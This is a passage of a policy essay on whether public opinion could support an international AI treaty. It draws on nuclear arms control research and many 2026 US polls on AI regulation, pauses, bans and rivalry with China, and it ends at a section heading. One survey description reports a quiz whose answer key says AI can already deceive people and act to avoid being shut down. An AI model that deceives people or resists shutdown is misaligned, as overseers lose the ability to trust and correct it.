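The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which most of the world's governments supported in 2017, bans its members from having nuclear weapons. The United States opposes it. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) reports a survey experiment with 1,219 people that tested whether the government's arguments persuade Americans. A control group got no argument against the treaty. Each of the other groups got either one of three official objections or information about other people's opposition to the treaty.

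In *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) reran the analysis and found no major errors. They estimated these changes in support for joining the treaty, compared with the control group:

| Message | Change in support (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 | 4.5 |
| The need for protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 | 4.5 |
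| Opposition among other people | −10.4 | 4.5 |
| Harm to the older Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 | 4.4 |

The first two arguments had large and fairly reliable effects. The last argument's effect is less than two standard errors from zero, so it could be due to chance. Republicans responded most to the argument about protection, and Democrats to the one about enforcement.

In the control group, 72% of women and 58% of men wanted the United States to join the treaty. Reading a short official argument that the treaty was hard to enforce lowered those shares to about 50% and 41%.

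But none of the messages did much to change people's opposition to nuclear weapons. Officials could persuade people that this treaty would not work without making them less afraid of the weapons. An opponent of an AI treaty could likewise agree that the technology is dangerous but argue that China would cheat. A poll that measured only how worried people were about AI would miss the resulting loss of support for the treaty.

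The experiment probably overstates what a government could achieve in a real debate, where supporters of the treaty would respond and many people would ignore both sides. Official arguments also have less effect in some countries. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog surveyed 1,333 people in Japan for *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion* and found about 75% in favour of joining the ban, with 17.7% opposed. Neither policy arguments nor social pressure turned them against it. The likely reason is that people in Japan have been thinking about nuclear weapons since Hiroshima, and most have already made up their minds. Americans have had only a few years to form a view on AI treaties, so official arguments may influence them more.

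### Why hawks get treaties approved more cheaply

Senators need cues too. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, start from the saying that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that a hawk can make peace without looking weak. They think a dove could have gone too, but "his ticket would have been more expensive". They call the difference the ratification premium and explain it with a formal model and four case studies.

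In the model, each politician weighs the cost of military spending against the influence it buys abroad. If a country spends a share *m* of its resources on its forces and its rival spends a share *f*, the value to a politician is

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

where *g* measures how much that politician cares about the contest with the rival. Hawks have a high *g* and doves a low one. The level of spending a politician likes best is √(*g* × *f*) − *f*.

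As an invented example, suppose the country spends 20% and its rival 10%. A hawk with a *g* of 1 would like to spend about 21.6%, and so would reject any cut that the rival did not match. A dove with a *g* of 0.6 would like to spend about 14.5%, and would accept a cut all the way to 10% even if the rival cut nothing. If the hawk signs a treaty, senators can therefore infer that the hawk expects the rival to comply. The dove's problem is that senators learn much less from its signature, because it might have signed even if it expected the rival to cheat.

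A dovish president therefore needs an endorser, a senator who knows as much about the rival as the president does and would reject cuts if they expected the rival to cheat. Defence specialists are the obvious candidates, but they tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, so they may want something in return for supporting a treaty that cuts more than they would like.

Kreps and colleagues argue that other senators can trust an endorsement they know the president won with concessions, because an endorser who expected the rival to cheat would have demanded much more. A moderate concession therefore suggests that the treaty is safe. In their model, a more dovish president proposes deeper cuts and makes larger concessions to win support for them. These concessions will usually be military, since a senator who traded a vote on nuclear security for an unrelated project would not be very convincing.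 Much of what a dovish president cuts under the treaty may therefore be offset by spending on weapons the treaty doesn't cover.

The model does not include voters. This looks reasonable for arms control, at least in 2010. A Pew survey taken just before the Senate voted on New START that year found that 52% of Americans had heard only a little about the treaty and 31% had heard nothing. A majority still supported it. With so few people paying attention, senators took their decisive cues from each other.

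### Two pairs of presidents

The first pair of cases is Richard Nixon's 1972 agreements and Jimmy Carter's SALT II. Nixon had to satisfy the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who made a late demand for new weapons. He agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, but Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later said the administration was "determined to do" this anyway. Kissinger's deputy said during the Moscow summit that the Republican right would make trouble but had "nowhere else to go".

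Carter had cancelled the B-1 bomber and promised in his inaugural address to work towards abolishing nuclear weapons. Two days after the 1978 midterm elections, a White House aide calculated that Carter needed 20 of the 24 undecided senators to ratify the treaty. Carter looked for an endorser and eventually found Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom other senators trusted on military matters. Nunn and two colleagues wanted defence spending to grow by at least 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3%. He resisted, but on 12 December 1979 he announced an increase of about 4%. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month.

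On this account, SALT II was closer to success than its long wait for a vote suggests. Dan Caldwell, a political scientist whom Kreps and colleagues cite, thought the Senate would have approved it in August. Even after Carter raised his offer, Nunn and eighteen other senators wanted more, and on 17 December they wrote to him again to complain about American military weakness.

George W. Bush and Barack Obama make a closer comparison because their treaties were similar. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 required each side to reduce its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. It relied on inspections from an earlier agreement, and John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". The Senate approved it 95–0. New START, which Obama signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 and had its own inspection system. But it counted each bomber as one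 warhead, however many it carried, so by some counts it cut less. Obama had to fight for months to get it approved.

Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia for Obama, told the researchers that Bush could have relied on "trust us", but that senators did not trust Obama to have got the best deal. Senator Jeff Sessions made much the same point in public, arguing that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons could not be an effective negotiator. In the terms of the model, Sessions was saying that he could not infer anything from Obama's signature about whether the treaty was safe.

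With only four cases, it is hard to separate the effect of the president's reputation from everything else that changed. Relations with Moscow were improving in 1972 and good in 2002, but they were getting worse in 1979, and in 2010 senators remembered Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia. Opponents may also have acted out of party loyalty, to deny a Democratic president a victory, and Kreps and colleagues accept that this motive is practically impossible to tell apart from hawkishness. In their voting table, at least 96% of the Democratic senators who voted supported each of the treaties that Republican presidents signed, but only 7% of Republicans supported the test ban that Bill Clinton signed.

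### What New START cost

Obama needed at least nine Republican votes. His administration focused on Jon Kyl, who had organised the test ban's defeat in 1999 and whom other Republicans treated as their negotiator. Officials contacted or met him at least thirty times between August 2009 and November 2010.

Obama promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal when he sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010. After Republicans made large gains in the midterm elections, he added $4.1 billion, which brought the plan to about $85 billion over ten years. Kyl still withdrew his support that November. The administration kept the offer open and won the endorsement of another Republican, Bob Corker of Tennessee. Secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents also endorsed the treaty. On 18 December Obama assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit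 missile defence, and later that month the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26.

Obama agreed that the arsenal needed some modernisation and would have paid for part of it without a treaty, so the premium was less than $85 billion, though nobody knows by how much. Kreps and colleagues think the promises went beyond what he preferred, and some of his supporters criticised him for failing to deliver disarmament.

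New START expired in February 2026, after the single five-year extension its terms allowed, but the submarines, missiles and bombers in the modernisation programme should remain in service for decades. A president who accepts long-lasting weapons in return for a temporary limit has made a worse trade than the Senate vote suggests, unless the weapons were needed anyway or the years of restraint were worth the money.

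The equivalent for an AI treaty might be money for military AI, or for computing that the treaty still allowed. This could be harder to arrange. A rival may reject the treaty if the side payments make its own restraint unsafe. Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered, but a new submarine is easy to distinguish from a warhead that a treaty limits. Chips bought for a permitted purpose might also be used to train a forbidden system, so Beijing would have more reason to object. The president would also have more groups to win over. Few interest groups take part in debates on arms control, whereas AI companies would lobby hard and could give senators their own technical advice, which would reduce the president's information advantage.

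### When opinion favours a race

Leaders can also encourage a race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, leading Democrats warned of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy used the warning in his 1960 presidential campaign. Secret photographs from spy planes gave Dwight Eisenhower reason to doubt the gap, but he could not publish them without revealing how he got them. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead. Kennedy had already expanded the American missile programmes, and he did not reverse the increase.

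In 1976 a group of former officials and other prominent people founded the Committee on the Present Danger, an example of elites campaigning outside government. It argued that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and that Washington was failing to respond, and it became one of the main opponents of SALT II. Ronald Reagan was a member, and as president he gave two of its founders, Eugene Rostow and Paul Nitze, senior jobs in arms control. It is hard to tell how many voters the committee persuaded, because the invasion of Afghanistan and the hostage crisis in Iran were also pushing voters towards its views.

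By the 1980 election, people in most of the country wanted higher defence spending, and Congress responded. In *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, Bartels (1991) compared opinion in each congressional district during the campaign with its representative's votes on the defence budget the following year. He estimated that public demand added almost $17 billion to the Pentagon's appropriation for 1982, about 10% of the total. Less than $1 billion of this came from districts where the seat had changed parties, the race had been close or Reagan had helped the winner. Even representatives with little to fear at the next election therefore seem to have followed their constituents' wishes.

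Bartels found that Congress responded strongly to public opinion on defense spending, which counts against the view that leaders decide and voters merely follow. A response in spending is more convincing evidence than a symbolic resolution. However, he measured how Congress responded to opinion in 1980, and his estimate doesn't show how much of that opinion came from Reagan, the Committee on the Present Danger or the news.

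Within two years of that election, large majorities supported a nuclear freeze. People could consistently want both a stronger military and a mutual halt, but Congress could deliver the first much more easily because it needed only an ordinary budget vote. If public opinion swung between fear of AI and fear of China, as it swung over nuclear weapons, alarm about China could produce new spending long before alarm about AI produced a treaty.

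### Whether voters get what they want

Political scientists disagree about whether ordinary voters have any influence on policy. In a 2014 paper, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared what the government did on 1,779 policy questions with the views of people on middle and high incomes and the positions of interest groups. They concluded that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence, and that average citizens had little or none. If they are right, campaigners could persuade most of the public to support a limit on AI and still not get one unless wealthy people or businesses wanted it too.

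The main objection is that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same thing. Washington Monthly's *To Influence Policy You Have to Be More Than Rich* (2016) notes that Gilens and Page acknowledged this themselves, though most press coverage ignored it. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien looked at the questions on which the two groups disagreed and found that the rich got their way only slightly more often.

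Bashir (2015) ran Gilens and Page's method on simulated data and argued that it tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people. Gilens and Page published a response. In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens"?* (2026), the political scientist Peter Enns still defends his view that the data "cannot support these conclusions". His questioner replies that most people always understood the claim that politicians listen to the rich as a relative one.

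That reply seems fair. The critics have seriously weakened the claim that average citizens have no influence, but not so much the claim that wealthy people and organised interests have more. When two groups agree about nine times in ten, it is hard to tell statistically which one influenced the government. Elite cues make this harder still, because a policy may match public opinion only after leaders have persuaded the public to support it.

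None of this research is about AI, and an AI limit could be one of the less common questions on which the groups disagree. The companies it restricted would have a lot of money at stake. Washington Monthly suggests that the rich are especially good at blocking change, and a treaty that needs 67 votes is easy to block. Bartels's result does not contradict this, because nobody powerful had to lose in 1981, when voters, the president and defence companies all wanted more military spending.

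### A president who favours racing

A president who has spent years promising to beat China in AI should be able to get an agreement with China approved more easily than a dove could. Republican senators would not suspect such a president of wanting limits for their own sake, and if past treaties are a guide, most Democrats would vote for the agreement. The president's supporters would hear the case from someone they already trusted, which matters most when the parties are divided on a question. Reagan's turn to arms control is the obvious precedent.

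The difficulty is reaching an agreement at all. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, a very hawkish president makes no treaty, because the least the rival will accept is more than the president will give up. A moderately hawkish president makes one but offers only that minimum. Applied to AI, the model implies that the presidents who could most easily get strict limits through the Senate are the least likely to propose them. Any deal they reach may be closer to the 1972 agreements, which left the United States free to put several warheads on each missile.

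A hawkish leader may also be a less dependable partner. The model in *In the Shadow of Elections* implies that a hawk has more power than a dove to reopen a deal after an election, because a hawk's threat to abandon it is more credible. Beijing would have to weigh that risk before conceding anything valuable.

The hawk's advantage also depends on senators believing that the president would refuse an unsafe deal. They could believe this of Nixon on missiles, but they might be less sure about a president who favoured racing mainly for commercial reasons and could accept a weak AI agreement in return for better trade terms. Donald Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping in 2026 have covered only talks and understandings so far, so senators have not had to make that judgement. If they doubted his motives, he too would need others to endorse the agreement, probably from among the Republicans most hostile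 to China, who would be likely to want concessions in return.

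## How firm is public support for limits on AI?

In 2026 polls, majorities of Americans favoured almost every limit on AI that pollsters described. The nuclear freeze polled similarly well, though many of the people who supported it had never heard of the campaign. Support for a limit on AI depends heavily on the alternative a pollster offers. It is highest for regulation in general, lower for banning advanced AI, and mostly lower still for international rules. People divide when a limit might mean falling behind China.

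### Rules for AI companies

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) give the full wording and party results of a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. One question offered a choice between no regulation of AI systems and "regulatory guardrails" that would require companies to protect their most advanced models against extreme risks, including help with bioweapons and escape from human control. Respondents preferred guardrails by 78% to 8%, and support was similar among Democrats (82%), Republicans (77%) and independents (74%).

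The institute recruited its sample from online panels that people volunteer to join, so its respondents may be unrepresentative even after weighting. But surveys that recruit at random have found similar views. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two such surveys of about 1,300 adults each, one in February and March and the other in June and July. In both, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers.

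Some of the largest majorities come from questions that made agreement easy. The AI Policy Institute found 86% in favour of a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Neither statement mentioned a drawback or came with an opposing argument. A third item, with 84% agreement, combined a claim that losing control is a serious risk with a demand that Congress address it, so respondents who accepted only one of the two could not say so.

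Support stays high when pollsters mention a downside. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) reports that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% would not. The AI Policy Institute told respondents that critics thought a formal safety review before release would create red tape and slow innovation. Respondents still supported the review by 65% to 19%, with almost no difference between the parties.

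In the summer of 2025, experts at the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed 1,202 adults on a proposal to make AI programs pass a government test before anyone could use them for decisions such as hiring or lending. The participants judged the arguments before deciding whether they supported the proposal. Between 59% and 69% found the various arguments against such rules convincing, including the warning that caution would hurt innovation. Afterward, 79% still wanted the test, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats, according to the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Support had been 81% in 2024.

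These results are about as reliable as polling on an unfamiliar subject can be. But Shaw, the pollster quoted in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), thought in June that attitudes to AI regulation "remain fluid". The Annenberg figures do not rule that out, because a total can stay at 68% while many people change their minds in opposite directions. A more serious limitation is that a safety test is much weaker than the limits campaigners want, since a company could pass the test and go on to build something more powerful.

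### Slowing down, pausing and banning

In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The parties differ much more on speed than on human control, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI is developing too fast.

Fewer people want AI development to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll published twelve days earlier, likewise reports that Americans want to slow development without stopping it.

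Other polls found majorities for a pause. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 adults that the firm Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute reports that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents could support more than one approach, and at least 37% must have supported both. A government would have to choose between letting companies continue slowly and making them stop, so many of these respondents were probably expressing a general wish for caution.

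Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) also includes a more demanding question about "superhuman AI", defined as AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. Respondents read that definition and a statement that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks. Thirty per cent said that nobody should ever develop it, about 34% would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, and 16% would let development continue under current conditions. A permanent ban therefore had less than half the support of the pause.

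A year later the same firm asked 1,000 registered voters about companies building superintelligent AI, meaning AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% were opposed. This figure can't be compared directly with the 30% opposed in 2025 because the questions are too different. People who wanted proof of safety first could choose that answer in 2025 but might well have said "oppose" in 2026.

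The best-known result of the autumn has the same problem. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) covers a poll on a proposal in Congress that would pause AI development until guardrails are in place and ban superintelligence completely. Voters who wanted guardrails but had no firm view on superintelligence could easily agree with it. The 68% is good evidence that the proposal sounds reasonable to most voters, but it doesn't show that 68% want a permanent ban.

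The 2025 Bryson Gillette survey also suggests that support for limits might grow as people learn more. Among the highest scorers on its test of what AI could already do, 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. But the test's correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who believe that are likely to be more worried about AI, so there would be some link between scores and worry even if learning more didn't make people more worried. Frequent users and self-described experts were more open to letting technology companies take part in decisions.

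### The same ban with two different alternatives

The AI Policy Institute's questions on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI, show most clearly how much support for a policy depends on the alternative offered. In one question, respondents chose between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific regulation. They preferred the ban by 57% to 21%. When another question changed the alternative to allowing data centres with guardrails on the AI systems, support for the same ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the guardrails.

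The ban was the same in both questions. If the same people answered both, as the toplines indicate, at least a third of those who chose the ban in the first question did not choose it in the second. Besides safety rules, the guardrails option mentioned worker retraining and other job protections, which may be why some people switched.

The institute did the same with a ban on building AI systems more powerful than those that already exist. This ban was really a pause, since it would apply "for the time being" and end when research had shown that the more powerful systems would be safe. The change was even larger:

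| Ban, and the alternative to it | All (%) | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Independents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on local data centres, against no AI rules | 57 | 63 | 49 | 59 |
| Ban on local data centres, against guardrails | 38 | 44 | 29 | 41 |
| Ban on more powerful AI, against no regulation | 63 | 73 | 56 | 60 |
| Ban on more powerful AI, against guardrails | 21 | 26 | 18 | 19 |

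A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters, including most Republicans, would make more powerful AI illegal for now, and an AI company lobbyist could truthfully report that only 21% would. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that the 63% looks more like opposition to leaving AI unregulated than support for prohibition. This seems right, and it matches what Daniel Colson, the institute's director, told TIME after an earlier poll, which was that people overwhelmingly wanted a third path between stopping AI and giving the industry free rein.

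Voters who would accept a ban if the government did nothing else have a real preference, so 21% is not necessarily a truer measure of support than 63%. That preference matters when the government does nothing else, and senators face a similar choice when they vote yes or no on a treaty. If the country had no serious AI rules at the time, the 63% might better indicate how their constituents would feel.

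Opponents would try to offer something milder, as Reagan's supporters did in 1982 with their own version of the nuclear freeze. A president who wanted to avoid an AI treaty could offer domestic guardrails instead. If so, on these figures, about two-thirds of the people who chose the ban over no regulation would no longer choose it, and most of them would probably feel they had got what they wanted.

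Opinion on data centres may also have little to do with opinion on AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to a local data centre rose by 12 points in four months, to 61%, while its broader measures of opinion on AI stayed the same. A movement that recruits people through local fights over data centres may find that many of them have no strong view about an AI treaty.

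### Treaties and international bodies

Most polls on AI limits don't mention other countries, but in its June survey the AI Policy Institute asked whether the United States should work with them on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI. Before answering, people read that coordination with allies would make standards more effective. They also read opponents' argument that agreements could constrain American companies while "adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions".

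Overall, 55% were in favour and 26% against. Democrats favoured it 55% to 28%, Republicans 49% to 33% and independents 60% to 16%. The lead is comfortable, but support is about 10 points lower than for the safety review, and this was one of the few oversight proposals in the survey without a Republican majority. According to a chart heading in *The AI Safety Majority*, every oversight measure tested got more than 65% support among Republicans, but the chart omits this one.

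The proposal in the question is also much weaker than a treaty with China. The standards would be "shared", which need not mean binding, and the supporters' argument mentioned only allies. People who supported the standards had read that China might stay outside them. An agreement that bound China equally could therefore be more popular, or it could be less popular if people doubted that China would keep it.

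The 2025 Maryland survey is the best evidence on support for a treaty specifically. It covered a proposal for the United States to work toward a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which can use AI to fire on targets without human control. An international agency would enforce the ban. Respondents first read a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against the proposal. Experts from each side of the debate had reviewed this material for accuracy and balance.

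Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing. These included the claims that such weapons could reduce civilian casualties and that enemies might gain the upper hand if the United States and its allies restrained themselves. The second is the usual objection to any limit on a leading power. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing, including that the weapons could get out of control and that nobody would know the real risks until armies had deployed them.

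After all this, 74% favoured the treaty. Support differed little between Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%), or between the most Republican states (71%) and the most Democratic ones (76%). Since at least 60% had found each opposing argument convincing, at least 34% of the whole sample must have been convinced by an opposing argument and still favoured the treaty.

This result is impressive, but it is probably close to the best that supporters of an AI treaty could hope for. Respondents heard both sides equally, minutes before answering, and no party leader was telling them what to think. In a real debate, many people would hear mostly one side. An official argument about weak enforcement turned many Americans against the nuclear ban treaty. The Maryland proposal included an enforcement agency, which answered that objection in advance. The survey also had no comparison group that skipped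 the arguments, so there is no way to tell how many people the opposing arguments had already turned against the proposal before the final question.

Limits on autonomous weapons are also easier to support than limits on general AI, because few people use such weapons and banning them would not affect chatbots or medical research. Even so, support had fallen from 81% in March 2024 to 74%. Support for domestic rules in the same surveys changed less, by no more than 2 points for testing, audits and disclosure of training data, and by 3 or 4 points for rules on deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes). The 7-point drop may be the start of a trend or a difference between two samples, but it is at least a reason to doubt that support for international limits is as settled as support for domestic rules.

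*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) draws on a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, who judged six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and human control. The publics were "conditionally permissive", with no blanket opposition. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. One possible explanation is that people who find AI dangerous do not want to face it unarmed. If so, making the public more afraid of AI could increase support for military AI programmes as well as for treaties.

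Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to asking how people weigh an international rule against a national one. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. These features varied randomly and independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

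Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first about 12 points more often than those that put innovation first, roughly four times the effect of either other feature. Americans were among those who cared most about safety, but the 2,012 surveyed had no clear preference between national and international rules. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

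Making a rule international neither raised nor lowered Americans' support for it in the experiment. This is better news for a treaty's supporters than it may sound, because a president would not obviously lose public support by choosing an international rule. But a movement could fully convince the public about safety and still find that most supporters were satisfied with an American law. The people who insist on a treaty would mostly be those who think limiting one country is useless, and the experiment does not show how many there are. It also left out features that would matter in a treaty debate, such as whether China took part, how inspectors would check compliance and what the United States would give up.

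*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults conducted in March and April 2025 by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation. In the survey, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among those who did pick one of the arrangements on offer, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business.

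The researchers treat "none of the above" as no opinion, but it could also mean that people distrusted everyone on the list. That would fit the AP-NORC poll, in which 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Adding the two kinds of partnership together also overstates the case for international bodies, because a partnership between Washington and American companies is not international.

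In their statistical analysis, each extra point that people gave to the importance of monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%. Worry about Chinese leadership in AI had no significant effect on that choice, though it made people somewhat more likely to choose the American government. So people who feared China were not noticeably hostile to international management, though they may have imagined a partnership without China.

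Trust could become a problem once a treaty included China. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance*, finds that rivalry between countries affects how far people trust the bodies that might govern AI. People who saw AI as good for society, and those who supported international cooperation, had more trust in a wide range of actors, including rivals. This is a difficulty for a movement based on fear of AI, because the people most worried about the technology may be less willing than others to believe that a rival would keep an agreement to limit it.

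### When China might pull ahead

Most Americans do not think of their country as the leading AI power. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults, conducted from 22 to 28 June. Only 12% said the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, while 36% said China was ahead, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% were not sure. Even among Republicans, more put China ahead (30%) than the United States (17%). An earlier survey, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, found that Americans underestimated both countries' AI research.

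A voter who wrongly thinks that China is ahead may see an equal limit as a way of stopping China, but may also fear that a freeze would make China's lead permanent. Supporters and opponents of a treaty could therefore both appeal to this mistaken belief. A president who corrected it by boasting of an American lead might make people less willing to give up that lead.

Pew also asked how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing" AI. Forty-three per cent said it was extremely or very important, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54% said extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. Similarly, slightly under half of respondents to the September AP-NORC poll gave high importance to competing with China, and Republicans were more likely to do so than Democrats.

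RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 72% of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. This seems to contradict Pew's result, but a 6 is only just above the middle of the scale, and some of Pew's "somewhat important" group would probably have chosen it. RAND's respondents also answered more than a year earlier, so opinion may have changed a little. RAND found that people who said they were more familiar with AI applications attached more importance to American leadership. Growing experience of AI could therefore make the race matter more to voters, even if it also made them more aware of the risks.

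Many people want both safe AI and an American lead in it, and these goals don't conflict as long as nobody has to choose between them. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 71% said that keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining its strategic advantage mattered more to them than giving developers freedom to innovate. In the same sample, 82% wanted companies to prove they could control AI smarter than humans before building it, so at least 53% must have held both views.

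Pollsters who do make people choose between regulating AI and leading China get different answers. Change Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if these might cede the American lead to China (Swartz 2026, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less keen than Democrats or independents, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. A poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes actors, musicians and writers who see AI as a threat to their work, also found guardrails more popular than leading China in technology (Jones 2026, in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*).

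A Politico poll in September was less encouraging for supporters of limits. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead. Evidently, some people who thought AI might destroy humanity still did not want to slow down. They may have considered the risk small, or expected China to take that risk anyway.

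The most likely reason for the difference between the Politico and Change Research results is the wording. "Stricter rules" sounds compatible with winning, whereas "slow down" and "fall behind" suggest losing. Trump also argued against a slowdown because of China during the five months between the polls, which may have influenced respondents. An earlier poll for America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, found that the prospect of China leading in AI weakened support for restrictions, though only a minority favored rapid development.

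The table arranges the main results by how directly each question raised the prospect of a rival gaining.

| Date and sample | Limit | Cost that people heard about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026, adults | Independent safety standards for AI companies | Slower AI development | 86% for, 9% against |
| July–August 2025, 1,202 adults | Treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | Enemies could gain the upper hand | 74% for, after arguments on both sides |
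| June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Shared international safety standards | China continues without restrictions | 55% for, 26% against |
| April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter AI rules | The lead might go to China | Majority for |
| September 2026, Politico poll | Slowing down AI | The country might fall behind | Split |

The polls used different samples, took place on different dates and asked about different limits, so their falling numbers cannot be used to estimate how many points mentioning China lowers support. That would require an experiment that varies only whether China is mentioned.

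All the poll questions about China describe the United States holding back while China may not. None includes the option of both countries stopping, which is what treaty campaigners propose. The nuclear freeze movement learned early that it was much easier to win support for a mutual halt than for a unilateral American one. Polls that show concern about falling behind may therefore underestimate support for a mutual limit, although voters would still have to believe that China was complying.

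### Where the parties could come apart

Democrats and Republicans agree on keeping AI under human control and testing it before release. The gap between them was 5 points on guardrails and 2 on the weapons treaty. They disagree about whether AI is moving too fast, where the gap was 22 points, and about the importance of American leadership, where it was 20. Neither party has held 67 Senate seats since the 1960s, so a treaty would need votes from both. Republican senators would be answering to voters who care more than Democrats do about American leadership in AI.

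Guisinger and Saunders found that people resisted nonpartisan experts on issues that already divided the parties. If AI follows that pattern, an opponent of a treaty would do better to argue that it would give China the lead than to claim that AI is safe. Republican voters largely agree with Democrats that AI needs controlling, so a Republican senator who denied it would be contradicting his own supporters, many of whom already believe that a treaty would put China ahead.

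Support for mandatory safety standards could probably survive such a campaign, but support for a ban on more powerful AI probably could not, at least if opponents offered guardrails instead. Support for a treaty falls somewhere between the two. Existing polls don't show where, because they describe either a narrower agreement on weapons or a vaguer one on standards.

A decisive survey would describe one specific agreement, such as a ban on training AI above a stated level of ability, and randomly vary its terms between respondents. Some people would read that China was bound by the same limit and others that it was not. Some would read that inspectors could enter data centres in both countries and others that each government would report on itself. The stated drawback could also vary, from a delay in new medicines to the loss of an American lead. Comparing the answers would show whether people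 who say they fear falling behind object to any limit or only to one that China could escape.

The survey would then need to test the agreement against different alternatives, since voters may prefer a treaty to no rules at all but prefer an American safety law to a treaty. It should also give some people only the opponents' arguments, some only the supporters', some both, and a comparison group neither. Varying the party of the president named as the treaty's sponsor would show how far voters were judging the terms rather than the sponsor. Asking the same people again a few months later would show whether their views had changed.

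Such a survey would have to be larger than most of those above. Researchers need about 1,500 people reading each version of a treaty to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two versions. They could vary several terms at once without multiplying the sample size, because every person's answer would count towards each comparison. But even a national sample of 3,000 would include only about 30 people from a state with 1% of the population. Pollsters would have to survey an undecided senator's state separately to learn what the senator's constituents would accept.

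## Does opinion on AI turn into votes and policy?

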